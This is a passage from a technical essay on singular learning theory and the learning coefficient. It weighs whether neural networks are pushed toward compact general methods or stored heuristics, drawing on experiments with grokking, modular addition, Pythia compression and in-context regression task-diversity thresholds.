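Neither the bounds nor the trend with size favors search over other compact solutions. The formula uses the file's length in bits, whether the file holds a street map with a path-finding routine or one with a compass rule like the taxi network's. It does not include running time, so a slow search and a fast rule of the same length get the same guarantee.

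## The learning coefficient as a measure of effective complexity

In the volume argument, Wentworth treated every weight as either fixed or free, but most weights in a real network are neither. Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe set out in a 2009 book, replaces the count of fixed weights with the learning coefficient, λ. λ measures how fast the volume of nearly optimal weight settings shrinks as the allowed error shrinks. A network with a billion parameters can have a small λ, so λ is better than a parameter count for judging whether spare parameters remove the pressure to compress.

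### Volume near a solution

Statisticians call a model regular if different parameter settings always give different predictions and every small change in the parameters changes the predictions roughly in proportion. A straight line with an adjustable slope and intercept is regular. A model that fails either condition is singular. Neural networks are singular, since rescaling a ReLU neuron's input and output weights can leave the network's output unchanged. Similarly, if a neuron's output weights are zero, its input weights have no effect on the network's output.

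Take the best weight setting in some neighborhood, and let V(ε) be the volume of nearby settings whose loss is at most ε higher. For small ε,

V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (−log ε)^(m−1),

where c is a constant, λ is a positive fraction and m is a positive whole number called the multiplicity. Logarithms here are natural. When m is 1, halving an already small ε divides the volume by 2^λ. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, therefore describe λ as the number of extra bits it takes to halve the error.

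A model with two weights is enough to show how λ works. For each loss, the table gives the area of nearly optimal settings when both weights lie between −1 and 1, out of a total area of 4. The first and last losses are examples from Lau and colleagues.

| Loss above the minimum | λ | m | Area at ε = 0.01 | Area at ε = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w₁² + w₂² | 1 | 1 | 0.031 | 0.00031 |
| w₁² | 1/2 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.040 |
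| w₁²w₂² | 1/2 | 2 | 1.32 | 0.22 |
| w₁²w₂⁴ | 1/4 | 1 | 2.13 | 0.76 |

With the first loss, the nearly optimal settings form a disc of radius √ε and area πε, so λ is 1. With the second, w₂ has no effect, so the nearly optimal settings form a strip 2√ε wide and 2 long. Its area is 4√ε, so λ is 1/2. The third loss is zero along both axes, and the nearly optimal settings form a cross with curved edges and an area of 4√ε(1 − ½ log ε). The logarithm appears because the two lines of perfect solutions intersect. With the fourth loss, the area is 8ε^(1/4) − 4ε^(1/2), and the first term dominates when ε is small.

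For a model with d parameters, λ cannot exceed d/2. The slope of the loss is zero at a minimum, so moving a short distance r raises a smooth loss by at most about Cr², for some constant C. Every setting within √(ε/C) of the minimum therefore has a loss within about ε of the minimum loss. These settings form a ball with volume proportional to ε^(d/2), and V(ε) can't shrink faster than that. In a regular model the loss rises quadratically in every direction, so λ is exactly d/2.

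An unused parameter adds nothing to λ. It multiplies V(ε) by the length of its range, which changes c but not the exponent. A solution that constrains 1,000 weights in the regular way and leaves the rest free has λ = 500, whether the network has two thousand weights or two billion. Wentworth claimed this, and it holds exactly when the spare weights are unused.

If a region contains several equally good solutions, the one with the smallest λ sets the exponent for the whole region, as *Almost Bayesian* (2025) explains. As the tolerance shrinks, nearly all the remaining volume lies around that solution.

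### Free energy and code length

A Bayesian learner starts with a prior probability for every weight setting and multiplies it by the probability that setting gives to the training data. If L is the average loss over n examples, measured in nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits), the factor is e^(−nL). A setting whose loss is many times 1/n above the best one nearby therefore has almost no influence. The total for a neighborhood is roughly e^(−nL) × V(1/n), with L now the loss at its best setting, and V(1/n) is roughly n^(−λ). Taking the negative logarithm gives Watanabe's formula for the free energy:

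F ≈ nL + λ log n.

The neighborhood with the lowest free energy has the highest probability. The formula leaves out terms that grow no faster than log log n. In a regular model the second term is (d/2) log n, the penalty in the Bayesian information criterion, which is used to choose between models. In a singular model the penalty is smaller and can differ from one solution to another. The learner's average error on new data exceeds the lowest possible error by about λ/n.

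The same quantity measures description length. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, consider a sender and a receiver who share a network architecture. The sender first transmits a description of a trained network and then the data, encoded with that network's predictions. They prove that some code of this kind has an excess length of

λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + a bounded term,

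compared with a code based on the true distribution of the data.

The code uses a finite set of representative predictors, chosen so that every predictor the network can express is within ε of one of them. Each representative gets a codeword of length log(total volume / V(ε)), so a representative has a short codeword if many weight settings come close to it. A smaller ε makes the data shorter to send but the network longer to describe. The extra length is roughly nε + λ log(1/ε), which is smallest at ε = λ/n, so the best precision, 1/ε, grows in proportion to the amount of data. The proof assumes that the examples are independent, that the number of possible outcomes is finite, that the network never gives any outcome a probability below some fixed minimum, and that some setting of the weights matches the true distribution exactly.

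With a million examples, λ = 5,000 corresponds to about 69,000 nats, or 100,000 bits. Unlike the bell-curve code for small weights, this code assigns no bits to unused weights or to digits that don't affect the predictions, so it can favor a short rule over a table even in a large network.

### When heuristics beat a general method

Suppose a network could solve a task either with a large set of heuristics, for which λ = 50,000, or with a general method, for which λ = 5,000. Suppose also that the general method predicts slightly worse, with a loss δ nats per example higher. The numbers are invented, but they show how the formula works. The heuristics have the lower free energy only if

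nδ > 45,000 log n.

| Examples | Complexity penalty the heuristics must overcome | Smallest δ at which they win |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 622,000 nats | 0.62 |
| 1 billion | 933,000 nats | 0.00093 |
| 1 trillion | 1,240,000 nats | 0.0000012 |

With a million examples, the heuristics would have to assign the right answers almost twice as much probability as the general method does (e^0.62 is 1.86). With a billion, 0.1% more would be enough. If δ is 0.1, the general method is favored until the dataset reaches about 7 million examples, and the heuristics are favored after that.

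This calculation does not include the number of parameters, so adding unused weights does not reduce the pressure to compress. But the pressure per example weakens as the data grow, because the penalty for complexity grows only with the logarithm of n, while the benefit of better predictions grows with n. Training a language model on trillions of tokens should therefore favor a much more complex solution even if it predicts only slightly better. With 100 billion examples, one more unit of λ adds about 25 nats to the free energy, which a loss reduction of about 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ nats per example is enough to offset.

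If the two solutions are equally accurate, the general method is favored at every dataset size, and its advantage grows with the dataset. If the heuristics are less accurate, both the accuracy and complexity terms favor the general method. At a billion examples, a shortfall of 0.01 nats per example adds 10 million nats to the heuristics' total loss, more than ten times their complexity penalty. The pressure to compress then hardly matters, because accuracy alone would select the general method, provided training can find it.

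The general method need not have the smaller λ either. A few crude rules could take less precision to specify than a full route-finder, and then small datasets would favor the rules and large ones the route-finder. Urdshals and colleagues describe this pattern as typical, with simple solutions that have a higher loss favored at first and more complex ones favored as the dataset grows. Physicists and learning theorists call the switch a phase transition.

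These break-even values are rough, because the terms the formula leaves out can still be large in a network with many parameters. With λ in the tens of thousands, those terms could shift the values considerably.

### Estimating λ

Mathematicians have calculated λ exactly for only a few kinds of model, including linear networks. For other models, researchers estimate it by perturbing the trained weights and measuring how much the loss rises. If a solution has a small λ, many nearby weight settings are almost as good, so the loss rises little.

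Lau and colleagues sample weight settings near the trained one with probability proportional to e^(−nβL). The inverse temperature β controls how strongly the sampler avoids high-loss settings. If the volume grows as ε^λ, the sampled settings have an average excess loss of λ/(nβ), so multiplying the measured excess by nβ gives an estimate of λ. The recommended value from Watanabe's theory is β = 1/log n.

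Each sampling step moves the weights slightly down the gradient for a random batch of data, adds random noise, and pulls the weights back toward their trained values. The researcher has to choose the step size, the number of steps, the temperature and the strength of the pull. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) points out that nobody has proved that the sampler converges for such networks, and that choosing these settings can take a lot of work when the true λ is unknown.

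Estimates of the learning coefficient λ are fairly good where its true value is known. Lau and colleagues obtained accurate values for linear networks with up to 100 million parameters. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (Lakkapragada, 2025) tests products of two matrices with 100 inputs and outputs. For a product of rank r, theory gives λ = r(200 − r)/2, and a curve fitted to his estimates is 11% to 13% lower. For polynomials of high degree, though, his estimates fell below half the number of coefficients, which is the value for a regular model. A likely reason is that he restricted the inputs to a short interval where the high powers contribute almost nothing (0.5²⁰ is about one in a million), so the sampler could change their coefficients freely. He suggests instead that the restriction makes the model singular, but two different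 polynomials never agree on a whole interval, so it should remain regular. The estimate measures complexity at a particular precision, and the true λ is the limit of perfect precision.

Lau and colleagues also estimated λ for an 18-layer image-recognition network trained on CIFAR-10. A higher learning rate, smaller batches and more momentum each led to a lower λ and a higher test accuracy, even though most of the networks reached a training loss near zero. This is direct evidence that ordinary training choices affect the effective complexity of an overparameterized network.

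### Memorizing and generalizing networks

Modular addition allows a comparison between a stored table and a general rule. Panickssery and Vaintrob (2023), in *Investigating the learning coefficient of modular addition*, trained networks on addition modulo various primes. For comparison, they also trained networks on random commutative operations, which those networks could only memorize because the answers follow no other pattern.

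The estimated λ rose linearly with the modulus in networks that generalized. In networks that memorized, it rose roughly with the square of the modulus, as the number of answers does. Doubling the modulus therefore roughly doubles the complexity of the learned rule and quadruples that of the table of memorized answers. For moduli up to 25, the memorizing networks' λ was almost exactly the number of stored answers plus a constant. The estimates for the generalizing networks were within a factor of two of the theoretical value.

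These results agree with the efficiency account of Varma and colleagues, although the measure of complexity here is volume rather than weight size. Some redundancy also had little effect on the estimates. At the largest modulus, networks had learned four to seven circular representations of the numbers, yet their estimates differed by only about 10%. Larger networks had slightly higher estimates, but the estimates grew much more slowly than network size.

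Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, found a stronger effect of size. They used networks in which each hidden neuron squares its input, and the final λ grew in proportion to the number of neurons even though every network generalized. A wide network was therefore not a small network with idle neurons attached. Their formula for a typical solution with K neurons and modulus p is

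λ = K(3p − 1)/2.

Each neuron has 3p weights, and rescaling leaves one direction free. With 1,024 neurons and a modulus of p = 53, λ is 80,896, just below its ceiling of d/2 = 81,408. By this formula, surplus neurons each add nearly the maximum to λ, although Cullen and colleagues note that λ is lower if the trained network effectively uses fewer distinct neurons.

Cullen and colleagues describe grokking as a move from a memorizing region with high λ to a generalizing region with low λ. Their measurements from 100 training runs support this. The λ estimated from the training data alone rose to a peak while the network had memorized its examples, then fell as accuracy on new questions improved. Their formulas don't establish it. For the same network, they give a lower λ for memorizing (at most 27,136) than for generalizing (80,896), but the two values aren't comparable because the memorizing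 formula treats the input weights as frozen.

It is less clear that λ predicts when the change will happen. One reader of *Investigating the learning coefficient of modular addition* could not identify the start of generalization in its curves and thought the falling training loss might explain their shape. Lakkapragada trained 500 networks, of which 168 generalized late, and tested whether a larger drop in free energy went with a faster transition. Larger drops tended to go with faster transitions, but the relation explained little of the variation.

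### Compressing Pythia

Urdshals and colleagues looked for the same connection between λ and description length in language models. They used the Pythia models, which have 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters and published checkpoints from throughout training. They quantized the model at each checkpoint, rounding every weight to one of a limited number of evenly spaced values, and searched for the coarsest rounding that raised the loss by no more than 0.5 nats. This is a generous tolerance, since a 0.5-nat increase cuts the typical probability of the correct next token by 39%.

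If a grid cell has to fit inside the region of nearly optimal settings, the number of bits needed per weight is about

(λ/d) × log₂(1/ε).

A model with a higher λ should therefore need finer rounding. Over selected ranges of checkpoints, the required precision did rise linearly with the estimated λ, with R² values of 0.98 or more. Other tolerances gave similar curves. The study covers only training steps 2,000 to 90,000 because the original training runs seemed unstable after that.

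Other ways of compressing the models gave weaker results. When the researchers replaced weight matrices with products of smaller ones, models with a higher λ mostly tolerated less compression, but the largest model stopped following the trend late in training. Removing attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between positions in the text, produced curves too irregular to compare with λ.

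The estimated λ and the required precision both rose during training, λ smoothly in all but the smallest models. Two quantities that rise together can fit a straight line closely without one explaining the other, and plotting precision against the training step gave similar curves. The correlation is therefore weaker evidence than its R² of 0.98 suggests.

The absolute values are harder to believe. The estimates were in the hundreds for models with up to billions of parameters. With a tolerance of 0.5, the formula implies that a model with 6.9 billion parameters and a λ of 300 needs 0.00000004 bits per weight. Urdshals and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates are unrealistic for large networks. They used nβ = 30 because the value recommended by theory made sampling unstable, and they ran only 100 or 200 steps per chain. At that setting, an estimate of 100 means the sampled weights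 had an average loss 3.3 nats above the trained model's. The sampled models were therefore badly damaged, while the theory defines λ for tiny errors. The estimates may still rank checkpoints of one model correctly, which is how Urdshals and colleagues use them.

The learning coefficient's rise during training is consistent with the free-energy formula. A language model can still reduce its loss, and each regularity it learns can justify more complexity. The modular-addition networks had already fitted their training examples perfectly, so they could become simpler without losing accuracy.

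### Could GPT-3 have been smaller?

Vendrov had proposed a test in his comment on Wentworth's post. If training favored solutions that leave many parameters free, he argued, it should be possible to distill GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter language model from 2020, into a model with 10 to 100 times fewer parameters. Distillation means training a small model to imitate a large one. In practice, he wrote, performance dropped sharply after perhaps a twofold reduction, so most of the parameters seemed essential.

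Lucius Bushnaq answered that an optimum with half its directions completely flat would already be very large, so the volume argument doesn't require a factor of ten. He also doubted that free directions always line up with individual weights. For example, in a network that multiplies its input by a and then by b, every setting with ab = 1 computes the same function. This leaves one direction free, but deleting either weight makes the output zero, so using this kind of free direction requires rewriting the network or storing its weights less precisely.

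Meta's LLaMA-13B, released in 2023, outperformed GPT-3 on most benchmarks with about a thirteenth as many parameters. This undermines the idea that GPT-3's abilities required most of its parameters. It does not show that GPT-3 had itself found a compact solution, since Meta trained LLaMA-13B from scratch on about three times as much text. A small network must compress because it has little room, so its success is evidence for the effect of limited capacity, not for a pressure to compress when there is room to spare. The benchmarks also leave open whether LLaMA-13B stores as many rare facts as GPT-3.

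Compressing a model after training measures its slack more directly. Urdshals and colleagues cite industrial results close to Vendrov's factor of two: Meta roughly halved the memory its Llama models need by quantizing them, and pruning methods for Nvidia's chips remove about half the weights. But the slack depends on how long the model has trained. The Pythia models needed finer rounding as training went on. This was also true under a cruder rounding scheme from Kumar and colleagues' 2025 work on numerical precision.

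The learning coefficient offers an explanation for why heavily trained models quantize worse. More data make finer distinctions worth learning, and capturing them requires more precise weights. The region of nearly optimal weights gets narrower, so coarse rounding is more likely to push the weights out of it. The free-energy formula therefore predicts that a model will be hard to compress after a long training run, when n is large. Vendrov's test shows that GPT-3 didn't have much easily removable slack, but it can't show that there was no pressure to compress.

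### Gradient descent and finite data

Watanabe's formula describes a Bayesian learner, which assigns every region of weight space its posterior probability. Gradient descent follows one path from one starting point, and it could settle in a small region because it reached that region first. Cullen and colleagues note that gradient descent with a constant step size and noisy batches often behaves approximately like a Bayesian sampler, but they regard the full connection as an open problem. The formula also describes what happens as the dataset grows, whereas grokking happens on a fixed dataset as training continues. The theory can therefore identify which solution is preferred but not when the network will reach it.

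Modular addition shows that the optimizer can override the preference. In *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking*, Tian (2025) trained networks on a fifth of all sums modulo 127. With Adam, the networks learned the general rule at a learning rate of 0.001 or 0.002 but ended up memorizing the training sums at 0.005. The data were the same, so a Bayesian account that leaves out the optimizer cannot explain the difference.

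Vaintrob objects in *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* that, even for a Bayesian learner, the formula may need far more data than real networks see. The formula is exact when the number of parameters stays fixed and n goes to infinity, and in the worst case n must be exponentially large in that number. The theory also distinguishes weights that have no effect from weights that have a tiny one. With weights between −1 and 1, a loss of w₁² + 0.000001w₂² has a true λ of 1. But until ε falls below about one in a million, w₂ can take almost any value, and the volume shrinks as if λ were 1/2. A learner with fewer than a million examples would not distinguish w₂ from a weight with no effect.

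Real networks are full of such small effects. Vaintrob points out that the singular values of trained weight matrices tend to decline gradually, with no clear gap between the large ones and those near zero. Treating the small ones as exactly zero gives a free energy that is not even approximately right. He also cites an analysis of modular addition with squared error in which the free energy comes from a roughly fixed number of degrees of freedom per neuron rather than from any single singular solution. That fits the growth with width that Cullen and colleagues measured, since their networks also used squared error.

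Vaintrob still values the measurements, including his own with Panickssery, but would describe them in physics terms, such as heat capacity, that don't assume the limit of infinite data. This doesn't change the argument about compression much, because a Bayesian learner still prefers solutions that fill more volume at the precision its data can resolve. But λ may be the wrong exponent for calculating the strength of that preference, so break-even values like 0.62 and 0.00093 are illustrations rather than predictions.

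### Simple relative to what?

The other major criticism is that a low λ need not mean simplicity in any ordinary sense. Skalse (2023), in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, described a model whose 15 parameters determine a polynomial of degree at most four. One can arrange the parameters so that a complicated polynomial has a lower λ than a simple one. All of Watanabe's theorems apply to this model, and a Bayesian learner would prefer the complicated polynomial. Skalse concluded that the theory doesn't explain why neural networks generalize. To explain that, one has to know which functions the architecture makes easy. The experiments with random weights investigate this.

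Daniel Murfet, a co-author of both Lau's and Urdshals's papers, accepted the example. He replied that λ measures how hard it is to refine an almost correct setting of the weights within a given model, whereas the length of the shortest program does not depend on any network. In his view, the theory comes close to explaining how a model with surplus parameters can generalize at all, but is far from explaining why neural networks do so on natural data. Liam Carroll, who had written an introduction to the theory, called the polynomial example pathological and expected λ to correlate with program length in practice. Skalse expected that too, but said that deriving the correlation would require further assumptions about neural networks. Patrick Foré of the University of Amsterdam added that studying which functions an architecture favors could count as part of singular learning theory, and that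 researchers could look for a relation between λ and the functions favored.

Lakkapragada reports a case like Skalse's in a footnote about an experiment on fitting sine waves. He compared a wide ReLU network that memorized with a compact model built from sines and cosines. The wide network had the lower λ, although the compact model had the right form for the task. Comparing λ across architectures can thus favor the memorizer, so λ is safest for comparing solutions within one network.

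The argument about search requires comparing heuristics with search inside the same transformer. If the network needs separate weights for each pass through the loop in Dijkstra's algorithm, it must specify every set precisely enough to work, and each set adds to λ. Nobody has measured λ for both a network that searches and one that uses heuristics on the same task, so the values of 5,000 and 50,000 could just as well be reversed.

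## Experiments in which networks either store tasks or learn a general method

Several groups have trained a transformer on M tasks, where it can do well either by storing all M or by learning a method that also works on tasks it has never seen. The researchers choose M, so they can use few enough tasks for the transformer to store easily or too many for it to store at all, and then check which solution training finds.

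### One regression problem and two predictors

These experiments usually use linear regression. Each task is a list w of D hidden numbers, each input x is a list of D random numbers, and the answer y is wᵀx (multiply the matching entries and add them up) plus some noise. The transformer reads pairs of inputs and answers from one task and predicts each answer from the pairs before it. This is in-context learning, in which the network learns from examples in its input while its weights stay fixed.

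In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) drew M tasks from a normal distribution before training began. Each training sequence used one of these tasks with new inputs and noise. Only the tasks repeat, so the relevant comparison is between the number of parameters the network has and the number it needs to store all M tasks.

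A network that has stored the tasks can weigh each one by how well it fits the examples so far. Its estimate of the hidden numbers is

ŵ = p₁w₁ + p₂w₂ + … + p_M w_M,

where pᵢ is proportional to exp(−Eᵢ/2σ²), Eᵢ is the sum of task i's squared errors on the examples, and σ² is the variance of the noise. No other predictor has a lower average error on the training tasks. The general method is ridge regression, which makes no use of the list:

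ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy.

Here X holds the inputs so far, one per row, y holds their answers, and I is the identity matrix. Ridge regression has the lowest average error when each sequence has a new task drawn from the bell curve.

Suppose there is only one hidden number, w, and the two training tasks are w = 0.5 and w = 2. Let σ² be 0.25. The first example is x = 1, y = 1.5. The two tasks' predictions are off by 1 and 0.5, so their probabilities are 18% and 82%, and the stored-task estimate is 1.73. The ridge estimate is 1.5/(1 + 0.25) = 1.2. If the sequence comes from a new task with w = 1.2, then with more examples the stored-task estimate approaches 0.5, the closer training task, while the ridge estimate approaches 1.2.

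### The task-diversity threshold

The main network of Raventós and colleagues had eight layers of width 128. Each task had eight hidden numbers, and each sequence had up to 16 examples. With up to about 64 training tasks, the network behaved like the stored-task predictor, doing as well as possible on those tasks and badly on new ones. With more tasks, its predictions gradually became closer to those of ridge regression.

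To find a sharper boundary, Raventós and colleagues trained the network on more sequences from the same tasks. The extra training made its predictions less like ridge with up to 2¹⁴ (16,384) tasks but more like ridge with 2¹⁵ (32,768) or more, even though the stored-task predictor would have had a lower training loss. By the end of a standard run, the network had seen each of the 32,768 tasks about 3,900 times, so it had many opportunities to learn them.

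They tested two other explanations. The first was that the network had not trained long enough. Longer training should then have moved the threshold, but in a smaller network it stayed in place after four times as many steps. The second was that the network had stored all the tasks imprecisely. To imitate this, they replaced each task on the list with a small cloud of similar tasks and chose the cloud size that worked best on new tasks. The transformer still did better than this blurred list when there were 2¹³ or more tasks.

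Their results on capacity and weight decay bear most directly on spare parameters:

- **Small network.** With four layers of width 64, the threshold was between 2¹¹ and 2¹² tasks. Making this network wider or deeper raised it.
- **Main network.** The threshold was between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵, and making the network wider had no visible effect.
- **Weight decay.** In the main network, raising weight decay over three orders of magnitude consistently lowered the threshold. It also made the predictions above the threshold a worse match to ridge.

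A standard transformer layer has about 12 × width² weights, so the small network has about 197,000 and the main one about 1.57 million, eight times as many. The thresholds at which they switched to the general method, about 2,900 and 23,000 tasks, also differ by a factor of eight. Both networks therefore switched at about 68 weights per task, as one might expect if they had run out of room to store more tasks.

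But at Allen-Zhu and Li's 2 bits per parameter, 68 weights could hold about 136 bits, or 17 bits for each of a task's eight numbers. Even at the lower figure of 0.785 bits per parameter, the network could store each number to almost 7 bits. The network also needs weights to use the list, so it may not have had room to spare, but it was not obviously full. Making the main network wider also made little difference, which counts against a simple limit on storage.

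The weight decay result fits Varma and colleagues' efficiency account, in which decay penalizes a long list more than a compact rule. But decay can't be the whole cause, because the threshold also appears without it. Raventós and colleagues suspect some form of implicit regularization.

### Size can make the general method possible

Extra parameters can also help a network learn the general method. In *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*, Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022) made thousands of tasks from one set of handwritten digits. For each task, they multiplied every picture by a random matrix and shuffled the ten labels. A plain network that saw one picture at a time could only memorize tasks, and the number it could fit grew in proportion to its size.

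By contrast, a transformer that first read labeled examples from the task could handle a seemingly unlimited number of tasks, including new ones, if it was large enough and trained on at least 2¹³ (8,192) tasks. After 99 examples of a new task, it classified 74% of digits correctly. It also scored 62% on pictures of clothing, although it had trained only on digits. A network trained by gradient descent on the same 99 examples scored 70% on digits and 51% on clothing.

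The transformers trained on few tasks memorized the answers and gained nothing from the examples. Those trained on more tasks used the examples to identify which training task they had been given. The transformers learned from the examples of a new task only when trained on thousands of tasks, and small transformers did not learn to do this. This difference between small and large transformers is the first of the two effects of size in the 2019 argument, that a larger model can represent more algorithms.

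Kirsch and colleagues compared several architectures and found that the size of a network's state predicted its ability to learn from examples better than its parameter count did. The state is the working memory that carries information from the examples to the prediction. A transformer's state grows with the length of the input without adding parameters. An LSTM, an older recurrent design with a small state, scored only 25% on the digits.

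Training often stalled before the general method appeared. In one run the loss barely moved for about 35,000 steps and then dropped sharply. Larger batches shortened the stall and more tasks lengthened it, so some networks with very many tasks had neither memorized them nor learned the general method when training stopped at 50,000 steps. The stall disappeared when one arrangement of the labels occurred more often than the rest. This gave the network something easy to memorize first, so memorization can be a step toward the general method as well as an alternative to it.

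### A general method that gives way to storage

A network's solution may depend on when in training it is examined. In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) trained two-layer transformers with 2.65 million parameters on the same kind of regression. Networks trained on up to 128 tasks ended as stored-task predictors, those trained on 362 or more ended close to ridge regression, and those trained on 182 or 256 ended somewhere between.

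In networks trained on 16 to 128 tasks, error on new tasks first fell toward that of ridge regression, then rose as the networks specialized in the training tasks. This is the reverse of grokking, in which networks memorize first and generalize later.

Carroll and colleagues explain the detour as a tradeoff between loss and the learning coefficient λ. Ridge has a higher loss on the training tasks than the stored list but, with enough tasks, a lower λ. By the free-energy formula, a Bayesian learner therefore prefers ridge at first and switches to the list once it has seen enough sequences. Adding tasks delays the switch because it raises the list's λ and narrows the loss gap, since a long list drawn from a bell curve resembles the curve. With invented gaps of 0.001 in loss and 100 in λ, the learner switches after about 1.4 million sequences. With gaps of 0.0001 and 200, it switches after about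 35 million.

The measurements partly support this. For networks that stored their tasks, the estimated λ rose with the number of tasks and passed the level of ridge at about the number where the detour first appeared. But it stopped rising beyond 32 tasks, although a longer list should be more complex. Carroll and colleagues suspect that these networks had not fully learned the list.

A larger difficulty is that the formula predicts that networks will eventually leave ridge for any finite number of tasks, but above the threshold they never did. Carroll and colleagues list limited capacity, too little training, a loss of the ability to keep learning, and a real difference between gradient descent and Bayesian learning as possible reasons, but reach no conclusion.

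Limited capacity seems unlikely to explain the results of Raventós and colleagues. The table compares four networks whose tasks each consist of eight numbers. Raventós and colleagues built the 12-layer network for harder versions of the problem but also ran it on this one. The numbers of weights in their three networks are calculated from depth and width.

| Network | Weights | Tasks at the threshold | Weights per task |
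|---|---|---|---|
| Raventós and colleagues, 4 layers | 0.2 million | about 2,900 | 68 |
| Raventós and colleagues, 8 layers | 1.6 million | about 23,000 | 68 |
| Raventós and colleagues, 12 layers | 9.4 million | about 16,000 | 580 |
| Carroll and colleagues, 2 layers | 2.65 million | 128 to 362 | 7,300 to 21,000 |

The two groups defined the threshold differently: Raventós and colleagues used the direction in which further training moved the network, while Carroll and colleagues used where the network ended up. Depth, noise and training settings also differed. Still, weights per task vary by a factor of at least 100, which is far too much for storage capacity to set the threshold in every network. With 362 tasks, Carroll's network had about 900 weights for each number on the list but still learned ridge regression.

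### Complexity or speed

Two groups have tried to say what does set the threshold. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, propose a trade-off between loss and description length. They studied regression, a classification task, and a game in which the network watches balls drawn from an urn and predicts the next color. In all three, transformers moved between a stored-task predictor and a general one. The proposed log odds in favor of storage are

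γN^(1−α) ΔL − (K_s^β − K_g^β) log 2.

N is the amount of training, and ΔL is the loss advantage of the stored-task predictor over the general one. K_s and K_g are their respective description lengths. Wurgaft and colleagues estimated these lengths by running file-compression programs on each predictor's code and any data it needs. They fitted the constants α, β and γ to the behavior of trained networks.

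As in the free-energy formula, the shorter predictor is favored early in training, and the more accurate list can overtake it later. Wurgaft and colleagues fitted the three constants to some runs and then closely predicted the outputs of transformers in other runs, with an average R² of 0.97 for regression. The formula also implies that the time before storage takes over grows faster than linearly with the number of tasks, and they observed this in the urn game.

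They dispute one finding of Raventós and colleagues. In the urn game, even networks trained on a great many tasks slowly shifted toward storing them, so use of the general method may be a very long but temporary phase, even when it looks permanent.

*Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization* (Nguyen and Reddy, 2024) explains the threshold without appealing to a preference for simplicity. The network sees 100 labeled items, then must predict the label of one more. That item also appears among the 100, so the network can copy its label. It can also memorize every item's label, because all items come from a fixed set of K. The network memorized when K was below about 10,000 and copied when K was larger.

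Each label is a single bit, and the part of the network that memorizes has roughly 300,000 weights. When Nguyen and Reddy trained that part alone, it was on course to memorize every set they tried, up to 50,000 items. A lack of capacity therefore can't explain why the full network turned to copying at 10,000 items.

In this account, memorizing and copying are separate circuits whose outputs add up, and each learns from whatever error remains. Memorization begins at once. As it reduces the error, it also weakens the training signal for copying, and if it finishes first, copying never develops. The time needed to memorize K items grows as K^0.7, so ten times as many items take about five times as long. The time needed to learn copying depends on the number N of items in the input, not on K. Copying therefore develops when K is large enough that memorizing takes longer than learning to copy.

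The time to learn copying is proportional to N, so under this account the threshold should grow as N^(1/0.7), or N^1.43. The measured exponent was 1.41. Near the threshold, networks that differed only in their starting weights either learned to copy fairly soon or never did, as one would expect of a race.

Copying could also disappear later. The network keeps memorizing very slowly once copying works, and when it has memorized enough, the copying circuit no longer lowers the loss much, so weight decay removes it. Nguyen and Reddy saw this only when they applied stronger weight decay to the attention layer, which does the copying, than to the memorizing part. Weight decay therefore favored storage, although it had favored the general method in the regression experiments.

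### What each explanation predicts when parameters are added

If limited storage sets the threshold, doubling the parameters should roughly double the number of tasks at which a network switches to the general method. If the learning coefficient sets it, adding unused parameters should not change that number.

Wurgaft's formula does not include network size, so Wurgaft and colleagues measured its effect. Widening the feedforward layers moved the boundary toward more storage, and the fitted β fell exponentially with width. Even a small drop in β matters, because for a description of 10,000 bits, K^β falls from 100 to about 40 when β falls from 0.5 to 0.4. The penalty on complexity was apparently weaker in larger networks, which is the most direct experimental support for the objection that spare parameters weaken the pressure to compress. It also conflicts with Valle Pérez and colleagues'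 expectation that adding parameters would leave the bias toward simple functions almost unchanged. But the fitted β doesn't explain why the wider networks stored more, and they may simply have memorized faster.

On the learning-speed account, extra parameters matter only if they speed up one circuit more than the other. Song and Ye found that memorization gets faster as a network grows, so the threshold should rise with size until further growth no longer speeds up memorization. This matches the results of Raventós and colleagues, in which the threshold rose with size in the small network and did not change with width in the main one. Nguyen and Reddy do not claim that learning speed always determines the outcome, and they allow that other networks may run out of capacity.

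Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, found both limits in the same network. Their two-layer transformer predicts the next state in a sequence produced by one of K Markov chains, which are random processes whose next state depends only on the present one. It can work out which training chain it is seeing and recall that chain's probabilities, or it can count how often each state has followed the present one so far. The outcome depends on K:

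- **Below about 94 chains**, the network memorizes and never learns to count transitions.
- **Between about 94 and 7,000**, it learns to count first and memorizes later, so the general method is transient.
- **Above about 7,000**, it keeps the general method however long it trains. This figure is an extrapolation from how the delay before memorization grows with K.

The lower threshold depends on how quickly the network learns the counting circuit and how quickly it memorizes. When Gibson and colleagues slowed the learning of the counting circuit without changing the architecture, the threshold about doubled. When they sped up memorization by giving the network each chain's identity, the threshold rose tenfold.

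The upper threshold depends on capacity. Each chain has ten states and therefore 90 independent probabilities, so 7,000 chains have 630,000, while a transformer of this shape has only about 100,000 weights. At the lower threshold, it has about 12 weights for every probability. In the wide range between the two thresholds, the network first learned the general method, even though it had room to store all the probabilities, and then stored them.

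The upper limit depends heavily on which parameters one adds. Gibson and colleagues built a reduced model of the memorizing circuit, which summarizes the sequence in one vector and decodes it into predictions. The number of chains it could store grew roughly exponentially with the length of the vector, up to a length of about 100. Removing a layer from the decoder cut the number tenfold, while adding a layer before the vector hardly changed it. With a long enough vector and very many chains, the same circuit became a general method, because the vector could hold the transition statistics of any sequence.

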